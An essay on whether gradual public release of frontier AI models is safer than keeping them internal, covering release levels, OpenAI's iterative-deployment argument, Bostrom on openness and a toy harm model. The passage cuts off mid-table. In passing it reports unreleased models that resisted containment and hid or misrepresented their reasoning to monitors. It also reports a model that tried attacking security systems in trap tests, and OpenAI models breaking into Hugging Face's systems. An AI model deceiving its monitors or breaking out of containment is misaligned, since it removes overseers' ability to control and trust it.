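# Is gradual public release of powerful AI safer than secret development?

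## What release and secrecy mean for an AI model

A company that has trained a powerful AI model can release it to the public or keep it for internal use. Some developers think the safest approach is iterative deployment, which means releasing each stronger model as it is developed, watching how people use it, and applying the lessons to the next one. Others, including some at the same companies, think the strongest models should not be released until someone knows how to control them. A few would prefer that nobody train such models for now. The dispute is about frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of ability at the time. It centres on two American companies, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude).

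Release and secrecy are matters of degree. A company can stop at any of several stages between finishing a model's training and publishing it as a file that anyone can download.

### From training to release

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers first set these numbers by training the model on enormous quantities of text, a stage called pretraining. Post-training then shapes the model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines dangerous requests. Engineers save snapshots of the weights along the way. For research and testing, they also commonly keep a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request, including harmful ones. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so controlling a model means controlling who has copies of its weights.

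Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a document setting out the model's test results, traces its path from internal use to limited release. Early signs in training pointed to very strong abilities, and Anthropic worried that the model might damage the company's own computer systems. For the first time, it held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff at large use it. The model passed, and an early version went into internal use on 24 February 2026. Tests then showed that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Outside groups, including government bodies, also tested it. On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic published the card and announced that it would give the model only to a limited number of partner organisations, for defensive security work. Some critics want a wait far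 longer than 24 hours before a company may use a new model to build the next.

Internal deployment, the middle step, is the one outsiders see least. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) defines it as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) rejects that definition because it leaves out models that are sold to the public but also do sensitive work inside the company, such as generating training data or maintaining the systems used to train their successors. This objection seems right, and it makes more sense to define internal deployment as any use of a model for the company's own work, including building further models, whether or not the public can also use it.

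The version of a model used inside a company may also differ from the one released to the public. Stix and colleagues suggest that the internal version could run with weaker safeguards and have permission to read the company's code, use its computing clusters or even alter the training of later models. They concede that this is partly speculation, because companies publish so little about it. The internal-public gap in time is known for at least one model, GPT-4, which OpenAI had available internally for six months before releasing it. Outsiders seldom have any figure for the gap in ability between the best model inside a company and the best one the public can use.

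After using a model internally, the developer opens it to outside users, often a selected few at first and then anyone who signs up. They reach the model through an app or through a programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. Either way, the weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partners run, so the developer can log what users do, limit how much they use the model, block some requests, and shut the model off.

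Anthropic had to withdraw access to two hosted models in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for every customer. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. The order also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A developer can therefore withdraw hosted access within hours, though this means cutting off everyone. It cannot recall the code and answers that users have already obtained.

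When a developer publishes a model's weights, a practice called open weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, alter it or remove its safeguards on machines the developer cannot monitor. The developer can take down its own download page, but it cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

### Solaiman's gradient

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges these options in six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and its classification has become the standard one. Irene Solaiman, who worked at Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts downloadable models, based the levels on systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022. The examples in the table are hers, and the last column gives what her account implies about withdrawal.

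| Level | What outsiders get | Example | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher | There is no access to withdraw |
| Gradual or staged | Access that widens over a set period | OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) | Depends on the form of access at each stage |
| Hosted | Simple use through a website or app | Midjourney, ChatGPT | Yes |
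| Cloud or API | Requests from users' own software, sometimes customisation | GPT-3 at its launch | Yes |
| Downloadable | The weights | Meta's OPT-175B | No |
| Fully open | The weights, training data, code and documentation | GPT-J, BLOOM | No |

Releasing a model more openly lets more people audit and study it, and it spreads power that would otherwise collect in a few rich companies. It also makes misuse harder to trace and safeguards easier to remove. Solaiman found that developers had moved towards closed releases since GPT-2, and that language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be open while more powerful ones, especially those of large companies, tended to be closed.

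A developer does not always get to choose the release level. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted launch. Solaiman also warns that limiting a download to approved people is unreliable because they can pass the file on. The "no" in the table's last two rows can therefore apply to a model that its developer still considers restricted.

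The gradient classifies some models awkwardly. "Gradual" describes a timetable, and a model on that timetable may pass through several other levels in turn. "Fully closed" covers both a model that its developer has described at length and one whose existence is known only to a small group of staff. One set of weights can also be at two levels at once, as several were in 2026. Solaiman herself says that the scheme does not capture every detail of a release. It orders models mainly by who may use them, but a developer has two other things to decide.

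### Three separate choices

Releases differ in the size of each step in ability. A company can release models often, each slightly better than the last, or rarely, with a large jump each time. It can also release a single model in stages, as OpenAI did when it published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. Safe Superintelligence is at the other extreme. It was founded to build one product, an AI far beyond human ability. Stix and colleagues infer that the company will very likely keep all its earlier models internal, in which case the public would get the whole increase in ability in one step. Holding a model back delays the step without shrinking it, and if the company keeps training in the meantime, the eventual step grows.

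A developer must also decide who may use the model, and this decision shows most clearly that models are not simply public or secret. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of trusted partners. The June order named Anthropic's own employees, so people inside the company evidently had access to Mythos 5 too.

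The pattern has continued with their successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same model except that Mythos has fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific research tasks, and attributes the difference to tasks where the safeguards intervene. The public loses very little on that test, but it does lose access to the parts of security and biology that the safeguards block. Similarly, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced a general release of its model Astra, with the most advanced security functions limited at first to a small group of testers.

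*Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release, which makes a component of a system available, from access, which also depends on resources, how usable the system is and whether it serves the user's purpose. For example, someone may be able to download a very large model for free but lack the hardware to run it.

A company also decides what to tell outsiders, and it can disclose or withhold information whatever it decides about use. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and published a system card of more than 240 pages on it, the first time it had done so for a model that the general public could not use. OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before. OpenAI's *Safety overview* accompanied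 the broad release that followed.

The opposite case, in which a company uses a model without disclosing it, came to light through an accident. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security test, and Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased model played a key part in the attack. OpenAI has never publicly named that model and has since deactivated it. OpenAI did not know of the break-in until a week after it happened, which is a separate problem from keeping the model secret from the public.

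Disclosure can cover much more than test scores. Charnock and colleagues list what they want to know about models used internally: which tasks they do, how long they run without a human steering them, what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews, who has access, and how the company has tested its safeguards. California's law SB 53 already requires quarterly summaries of a developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the European Union's code of practice calls for information on how a model contributes to development, but neither specifies exactly what developers should disclose about internal deployments. One argument for withholding some information is that news that a company has moved much of its computing power to internal research might push its rivals to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would therefore give the public a summary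 and regulators the details. This seems workable for most of their list, though the public would have to trust the regulators.

### The harms at stake

Both sides worry about four kinds of harm. Misuse means that people deliberately use a model to do harm, such as breaking into computers or making weapons. Misalignment means that the model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend, so it can cause harm that nobody asked for. Concentration of power is the danger that the few who control the strongest models gain an economic or political advantage that no one else can check. Social disruption is the damage to jobs, institutions and public trust when new abilities arrive faster than people can adjust.

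Keeping a model internal affects these four risks differently. It makes misuse by outsiders harder. But a misaligned model can do damage wherever it runs, and OpenAI accepts that misalignment can cause harm during internal development as well as after release. Secrecy may worsen the concentration of power. The two camps disagree about whether delay gives society time to prepare for social disruption or just lets the changes build up and arrive all at once.

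### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

The argument became public on 24 November 2026, when the news site Axios published *AI employees sound alarm*. In it, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' unreleased models can be safely released. Her sources described models that were far more powerful than any on sale and had proved difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. They said some of these models hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a misleading version of it. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Some feared that executives would put profit before safety.

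Mills's account deserves to be taken seriously, but its evidence is thin. It relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, too few to establish what "many employees" think at two large companies. Mills gives no measurements, such as test results, failure rates or an estimate of how far ahead the unreleased models are. The public examples she cites, including an Anthropic mathematician's use of an unreleased Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mostly concern the models' abilities. Only the Hugging Face break-in directly concerns control.

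The figures OpenAI has published point the other way for at least one model. When OpenAI set traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI ran those tests itself, on a model it was about to release, and they don't show how the models it has kept back behave.

Neither company dismissed the concern. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and mentioned a delay in pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a compromise under discussion, in which companies would offer the strongest models only through products for business, science and mathematics. It adds that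 researchers also see risks in internal testing and use. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that Senator Brian Schatz called delaying action until next year indefensible, and that Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear from the employees directly.

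## The case for gradual public release

Most of the argument for releasing powerful AI gradually comes from OpenAI. The fullest early statement of it is *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023, three months after launching ChatGPT. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wrote that it wanted to deploy increasingly powerful systems and gain experience with running them in the real world, because it thought a gradual transition to a world with AGI would be better than a sudden one. It has since become more confident in this approach. In *Ten years*, a retrospective on its first decade, OpenAI called iterative deployment "one of our best decisions ever" and said that it had become the industry standard.

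### Four reasons to release in steps

OpenAI's 2023 essay combines four reasons for gradual release. They are worth separating because they do not all justify the same kind of access.

The best-known argument for gradual release is that real use exposes faults. OpenAI wrote that what seems right in theory often plays out unexpectedly in practice, and that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far. If so, a developer who tests a model only in the laboratory will miss some faults. By releasing weaker models first, the developer can make its mistakes while they do less harm, and it will face fewer situations where it has only one chance to get something right.

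OpenAI (2024) said in a comment to the NTIA, an American government agency, that it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt several state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to help with their operations. It could do this only because the models ran on its own service. The example is therefore a good argument for hosted release over open weights, but a weaker one for release over secrecy, because a company that had released nothing would have had no such misuse to detect.

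In a November 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, said he could think of no other engineering field in which people had made a product safer mostly by thinking about it. Aeroplanes crash far less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are much harder to find, because people used them, noticed the failures and corrected them. The comparison with AI works as long as each failure is small enough for people to recover and fix the design. Opponents of release doubt that this will be true of the strongest models.

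Another argument for gradual release, made by OpenAI, is that it gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. How much time they get depends on how often new models arrive, and the blogger Scott Alexander doubts that society can adapt at the present pace.

OpenAI's third reason is that people may not know what they want from AI until they have lived with it. Society has to decide what AI systems may do, how to combat bias and how to deal with lost jobs. OpenAI thought it better for people to work this out together "while the stakes are relatively low". This reason applies only for a limited time, because the stakes are low while models are weak and rise as models get stronger.

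Finally, gradual release brings benefits sooner than secret development. OpenAI expected that more use of AI would do good on the whole, and thought that wide access would lead to better research, less concentrated power and a broader set of people contributing ideas. Only the spreading of power is strictly a safety reason. The other benefits are still real reasons to release a model, though someone might weigh them against safety, because people who could have benefited from it lose something while it remains unreleased.

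A fairly small but varied group of users might expose most of a model's faults. Legislators might be able to prepare for a model they have never used if they have reliable information about it. But people deciding what they want from AI probably need to try it, and many of the benefits go only to people with access. So when a company releases a model only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, they can find some of its faults and get some of its benefits, but the public can do very little of the deliberation.

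OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it would significantly change its plans for gradual release if the balance of benefits and risks shifted, which could happen if releases empowered malicious people, disrupted society and the economy, or accelerated an unsafe race. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI wrote that if a model's risks outweighed its benefits, the company might test the model in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself.

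### Why the argument needs continuity

Learning from today's model helps with tomorrow's only if the two are alike. OpenAI made this premise explicit in its 2025 post. It had once expected AGI to arrive in a single moment, when AI systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. In that discontinuous world, it reasoned, a developer can only practise for that moment, by treating current systems with more caution than their apparent power justifies. It now saw the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. In this continuous world, it argued, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

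This premise assumes that ability grows in small steps and that safety lessons carry over from each step to the next. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. A model's skill at writing code might improve smoothly until one version can break out of an environment that contained the previous version. Safeguards that worked on the earlier version would then fail, even though measured ability had barely improved between the two. OpenAI partly concedes this in the same post, where it described insights from earlier models or different training methods as "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

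Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, disputes the premise in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He thinks there are important "phase changes" between models, after which the old precautions stop working or no longer match the new threats, though he agrees that nobody should expect an instant jump from useless AI to self-improving AI. He counts GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 as plausible past cases, and argues that the most important ones lie ahead. He thinks safety methods are likely to fail at about the time when failures become far more dangerous, because greater ability is a key cause of both.

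Mowshowitz nevertheless supported iterative deployment for the models of 2025, provided that developers took proper precautions and used it partly to work out when to stop. This seems a better formulation than OpenAI's because it keeps the benefits of learning from use without assuming that the next model will always be similar enough to the last.

In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often with minor changes each time. He was not convinced that OpenAI's releases would fit that description, since some systems could differ significantly from anything the company had deployed before.

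Even a minor upgrade can go wrong. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. Later that month, it abandoned the upgraded GPT-6.1 Astra because the model frequently ignored instructions, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*. OpenAI's experience building and releasing one model did not ensure that the next would follow instructions. This is a single case, and OpenAI noticed the problem before release, but it did so through internal testing. Anyone judging by the version numbers alone would have expected a small change.

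OpenAI's own forecasts also limit where this premise applies. In 2023, it wrote that an AGI able to accelerate its own progress could cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and that it expected the transition to end fast even if it started slowly. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* distinguished two schools of thought. One treats AI as a "normal technology" that gives society a chance to adapt, and the other is concerned with superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. OpenAI applied the first view to AI with roughly the capabilities of the time, which it wanted to spread everywhere with few additional rules. The case for gradual release is therefore strongest for models that resemble their predecessors, and weakest for recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems.

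Developers also partly control whether the public experiences AI progress as continuous. If a company trains several generations of models in private, the public gets smooth progress in one large step. Advocates of gradual release can cite this as an argument against secrecy, but it also means that smooth progress in the laboratory doesn't prove that the public will experience it smoothly.

### GPT-2, the first trial

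OpenAI first tried releasing a model in steps in 2019, with GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. It withheld the full version because it worried that people would use it for purposes such as phishing. It published a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. In its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, OpenAI said that four research organisations were studying both the August version and the unreleased full model. It planned to publish the full model a few months later, but said that their findings or malicious use of the August version could change the plan.

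Researchers at Cornell University, one of the partners, showed people articles written by GPT-2, and 72% of one group judged them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 articles to imitate how a propagandist would work. Another partner, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute, trained versions of the model to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Machine-written text was also hard to detect, as OpenAI thought a detector would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time and its own reached about 95%.

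In November, OpenAI published the full 1.5-billion-parameter model and gave its reasons in *GPT-2 1.5B release*. People had rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May one, so the last step added little credibility. OpenAI had also seen no strong evidence of misuse. It admitted that it could not be aware of every threat, and that motivated people could replicate the model without its help. More than five groups had already told it that they had replicated GPT-2.

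The staged release of GPT-2 was an encouraging but easy test of gradual release. OpenAI released a weaker version, studied the effects and used them to decide about the next, as the theory requires. But nothing bad happened, so the test never showed whether a bad result would have stopped the later releases. The lack of observed misuse is also weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-2's weights were downloadable and OpenAI could not see what people did with them. The replications suggest that holding back a model delays others only for a limited time when they know roughly how to build it.

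OpenAI has changed its view of GPT-2's staged release more than once. In its 2024 comment, it described the release as an experiment that gave people time to assess the models and gave OpenAI the confidence to publish the full weights. In its 2025 post, it described GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution" that came from the old belief that AGI would arrive suddenly.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who was closely involved in the GPT-2 decision, objected publicly. Nolan quotes him as saying that the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. He said that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared its lessons at each step, that many security experts had thanked it for its caution, and that none of this depended on thinking AGI would be discontinuous.

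Brundage was more worried about what the new account implied for later decisions. He thought it set up a burden of proof under which concerns count as alarmist and a company is expected to keep releasing models unless it has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

Brundage is right about the history. In 2019, OpenAI said it was continuing the staged plan, even after others had built larger models, to give the AI community a test case for future powerful models. This suggests it wasn't preparing for one sudden moment. OpenAI has since come to agree with him in part. In *Our principles*, from April 2026, it called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced in retrospect, but credited it with leading the company to discover iterative deployment.

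The harmless outcome does not settle whether the worry was excessive. Mowshowitz points out that critics had demanded the immediate open release of a model whose effects nobody understood. It turned out to have none, but the purpose of gradual release was to find that out cautiously. He overstates the case slightly when he adds that OpenAI could still turn the model off, because it could have cancelled the larger versions but not recalled the ones it had published.

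### Sutskever's second thoughts

The clearest alternative to gradual release came from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, who left and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024. In its founding statement, SSI called itself "the world's first straight-shot SSI lab", meaning that it would go directly to superintelligence without selling weaker models on the way. SSI said it would advance its models' abilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and would protect the work from product cycles and short-term commercial pressure.

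By November 2025, Sutskever was less sure. When Patel asked whether the straight shot was still the plan, he answered "Maybe". He still saw merit in it, because companies that sell products must join a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs on them, while a company outside the market can concentrate on research and come out only when it is ready. But he said SSI might change course because superintelligence could take a long time to build, and because he saw great value in having the most powerful AI out in the world where people can see it.

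He argued that people can't imagine future AI from descriptions. An essay predicting what AI will do may be interesting, he said, but watching an AI do it is incomparably more persuasive. He compared the difficulty to being young and trying to imagine being old and frail, and said most people who work on AI have the same trouble. He predicted that once AI felt powerful, companies would become far more "paranoid" about safety, and governments and the public would want to act. Over the past year, he said, he had come to place "more importance on AI being deployed incrementally and in advance".

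Sutskever also said that the two approaches differed less than they seemed to, because even a straight shot would end in a gradual release. The question was what to release first. He imagined a superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but learns any job quickly, so deployment would itself involve a period of trial and error.

Sutskever's change of view carries some weight, since he had built a company on the opposite plan. But it was a change of emphasis, and he said only that it might affect SSI's plans. In July 2026, SSI still described itself as a straight-shot lab in its announcement with NVIDIA, *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership*. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that one of SSI's investors expected a first model within days, while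 Sutskever stayed silent. Globes added that investors were thought to be pressing him for progress towards a product, so SSI may not be as insulated from commercial pressure as it had hoped.

His argument is also a more direct case for showing AI to people than for selling it to them. A convincing public demonstration might achieve some of what a release would. But it would reveal little about the AI's faults, and a company that runs its own demonstrations can choose what the public sees.

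### A toy model

The following calculation illustrates how much the case for gradual release depends on the speed of adaptation. The calculation is this report's own, and its numbers are hypothetical.

Suppose that AI's ability rises by 12 units over four periods. A developer can release 3 units in each period or all 12 in the last. Society absorbs a fixed amount per period by changing laws, building defences and learning new skills. The harm in each period is the square of the backlog, which is the amount released but not yet absorbed, and total harm is the sum over all periods until the backlog is gone. Doubling the backlog therefore quadruples the harm in that period, as might happen when courts or security teams have too many new problems at once.

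If society absorbs 3 units a period, it clears each gradual release before the next one arrives. The backlog is 3 in each of four periods, and harm is the square of the backlog, so the total harm is 4 × 9 = 36. After a single release, the backlog is 12, then 9, 6 and 3, so the total harm is 144 + 81 + 36 + 9 = 270.

If society absorbs only 1 unit a period, the backlog from gradual releases grows from 3 to 5, 7 and 9, and then takes eight more periods to clear.

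| Society absorbs per period | Harm from four equal releases | Harm from one release at the end | Advantage of gradual release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 36 | 270 | 7.5 times |
| 1 unit | 368 | 650 | 1.8 times |

Gradual release does less harm in both cases, but it loses most of its advantage when society adapts slowly. This result doesn't depend entirely on squaring the backlog. If harm were proportional to the backlog itself, the advantage would be a factor of 2.5 with fast adaptation and 1.3 with slow adaptation.

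The toy model adds up damage as if society could recover from any amount of it. If any AI with 9 or more units of ability could cause an irreversible catastrophe, gradual release would reach that level in the third period and a single release in the fourth. Gradual release would then be safer only if the first two releases gave some warning and the developer acted on it.

It also assumes that ability grows at the same rate whether AI is released gradually or developed in secret. But releases attract money and competitors. Mowshowitz thinks ChatGPT mattered mainly as a "starting gun" for interest and spending on AI. If gradual release raised the total growth in ability over four periods from 12 units to 20, a society that absorbs 3 units a period would suffer 369 units of harm, more than the 270 from a slower secret programme. It would also have more capable AI, a benefit the harm figures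 don't include.

The last omission is that society can also adapt using information alone, such as a detailed disclosure of what an internal model can do. If society prepared as well from information as from use, absorbing 3 units a period, only 3 units would remain at the single release, and the harm would be 9, a quarter of the harm from gradual release. If information worked half as well as use until the release, the harm would be about 79, which is worse than gradual release but far better than an unannounced single release. The case for gradual release therefore relies on Sutskever's claim that people can't imagine AI from descriptions. If he is wrong, disclosure could provide much of the benefit of release with less of the risk.

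### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

The case for gradual release suits companies that earn money from releasing models, as the news site The Decoder observed of OpenAI's new view in *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the industry, told Nolan that the 2025 post felt like "marketing" and was an excuse to release products without proper containment first. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called the approach "reckless experimenting on the public".

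When OpenAI released GPT-3 through an API in 2020, it openly gave both commercial and safety reasons. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work, and hosting the model would make misuse easier to stop. OpenAI's commercial interest in release doesn't make its safety argument false, but it is a reason to give less weight to what the company says and more to what it does when safety and revenue conflict.

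OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presents the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra as such a case, but a purely commercial company might also have cancelled it, because a model that frequently ignores instructions is a bad product. The day after the announcement, OpenAI also launched GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth of Astra's price, in the middle of a price war with Anthropic. OpenAI's pause in training and evaluating its most capable models in September 2026 is better evidence. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI says the pause did real harm to its competitive position. That is plausible, since Gulf News reported that OpenAI had fallen behind Anthropic in quarterly revenue, but outsiders have no figure for the harm.

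A company that releases models in order to learn should also say beforehand what result would make it stop. OpenAI did this loosely with GPT-2. In 2024, it went further, saying it would not deploy a model with "High" or "Critical" risk unless safeguards brought the risk down to "Medium". Its release of Astra, which may have "critical" hacking abilities, met that standard only if the safeguards work well enough. OpenAI judges that itself, under a framework it designed to be revisable. Trager complained in 2025 that the company seemed to be preparing justifications for departing from its earlier standards without showing that the new ones were better.

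The timing and size of a company's releases also help show whether its purpose is to learn from them. If it is, the company should leave enough time between models to study and correct the last one, even when a rival has just launched something. It should publish what it learned, including the embarrassing findings, and start with only as many users as it needs to find the faults, which may be far fewer than the number willing to pay.

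Outsiders can currently check very little of this. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model is used internally and another before it is released, but the bodies it names to review and oversee those decisions belong to the company or to the foundation that governs it. In 2023, it called for independent audits before new releases. An auditor with access to the evidence and the power to publish would do more to answer the charge of commercial motive than another statement of principles. A binding rule might make the motive matter less. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) proposes that no company may use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. Even a company that released a model only to make money would then have to give outsiders that time to look for the model's faults.

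## The case for holding powerful models back

Gradual release lets people learn from mistakes only if they can recover from them. People who favor holding powerful models back think some mistakes would be too large to recover from, and that a company can prevent such mistakes only if no rival is close behind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, made most of this argument in two papers from 2017 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed.

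### Openness and the leader's margin

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom asked whether the world would be better off if AI developers shared more of their work. He used "openness" mainly to mean putting source code into the public domain and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. A company that lets customers use a model on its own servers shares much less, so his argument applies most directly to published research and open weights, and less strongly to hosted release.

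In the short term, Bostrom favoured openness. Any number of people can use the same code or algorithm without using it up, so sharing it spreads the benefits at little cost. Over time, though, a company that cannot keep its ideas to itself may earn less from them and invest less in research. Bostrom found the economics inconclusive on whether a general rule requiring openness would speed up AI. He thought a single developer's choice to be more open probably would, and that faster progress would do more good than harm at that stage. For example, self-driving vehicles might eventually prevent most of the 1.2 million road deaths that occurred each year.

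Bostrom's long-term analysis concerns AI at or beyond human level, which raises two problems. The control problem is how to design AI that does what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to get the people who control it to use it for the common good. If openness speeds up AI development, there is less time to solve either. Safety researchers would also gain less from a general move to openness than other AI researchers, because they already share much of their work. The benefits of AI would come sooner, though. Bostrom thought all of this mattered fairly little, since a bit more openness would speed up development only modestly.

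He was more worried about the gap between the leading developer and the rest. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ only in computing power and data, so more of them compete for the lead and the gaps between them shrink. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build and can be built only after the rest of the AI is finished. A developer with a nine-month lead can build it and still be ahead, but one with a three-month lead has to skip it or let a rival overtake. The same applies to safeguards that reduce an AI's performance. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a developer can use it without falling behind only while nobody else has the fast version.

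The number of competitors matters too, because the more there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. When findings are open, the least careful person can determine how soon a system is switched on. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open* illustrates this with a Dr Good, who works out how to build a superintelligence and waits to test it, but publishes her findings. Dr Amoral downloads them and switches his machine on.

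Anthropic has since dropped a pledge to pause, for much the reason Bostrom described. It had promised to stop training if its models' abilities passed a threshold and it could not be certain they were safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that it abandoned this promise partly because, as an executive told TIME, unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that the company no longer promises to withhold a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". That may be less than the six months in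 Bostrom's example. This doesn't prove that openness narrowed the gap, since rivals can also catch up by spending more or hiring one another's staff.

Bostrom also saw safety benefits in openness. Outsiders may correct a company's wishful thinking. He thought wishful thinking was a bigger danger in judging an AI's safety than its ability, because developers get more objective feedback about what an AI can do than about whether it is safe. A closer race also makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI for itself. But he doubted that many competing AIs would keep each other in check, since AIs built from shared code might all have the same flaw.

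He therefore gave separate verdicts on different kinds of openness.

| What the developer shares | Main benefit | Main danger | Bostrom's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Useful tools spread, and outsiders can study the systems | The leader loses its margin for safety work | Less costly early on, dangerous near the arrival of advanced AI |
| Abilities and expected progress | Governments and the public can prepare | Rivals may race harder | Mixed |
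| Safety methods and known risks | Outsiders can help, and rivals can use the methods | Other technical secrets may slip out | Good |
| Goals and governance | Rivals trust each other more and feel less need to cut corners | Little | Generally good |

On this view, a company can withhold a model and still publish its safety research, test results and plans, much as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But Bostrom noticed that if a developer that is open early can stop sharing whenever it likes, nobody can rely on it to share advanced AI later, and that assurance was one of the main reasons to want openness.

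### Harm that grows with the number of users

A long lead gives a developer time to make a model safer. Bostrom also argues that some abilities may be too dangerous for the public to have, even if the developer has done its safety work well.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

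Bostrom's main example is a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the imagined world, one person still couldn't destroy civilisation, but hundreds of people would probably each destroy a city. Any randomly chosen person is unlikely to want to do so, but among enough people someone will, whether from hatred, delusion, a plan for extortion or curiosity. Bostrom calls those who would act in ways that destroy civilisation, even at great cost to themselves, the "apocalyptic residual".

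A technology that is destructive enough could threaten civilisation without being this easy to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years if the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions.

The number of people who have a dangerous ability can matter as much as the number who want to use it. Bostrom observes that if only one in a million people able to launch a nuclear first strike would do it, it would not be so alarming for a handful of people to have that ability. But if a hundred million people had it, about a hundred would use it.

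By the same reasoning, the expected harm from AI misuse is the number of users, times the share who attempt something catastrophic, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from each success. As a hypothetical example, suppose that one user in a million makes an attempt each year and that each success kills 10,000 people.

| Users | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected successes a year | Chance of at least one success | Expected deaths a year |
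|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10% | 0.0004 | 0.04% | 4 |
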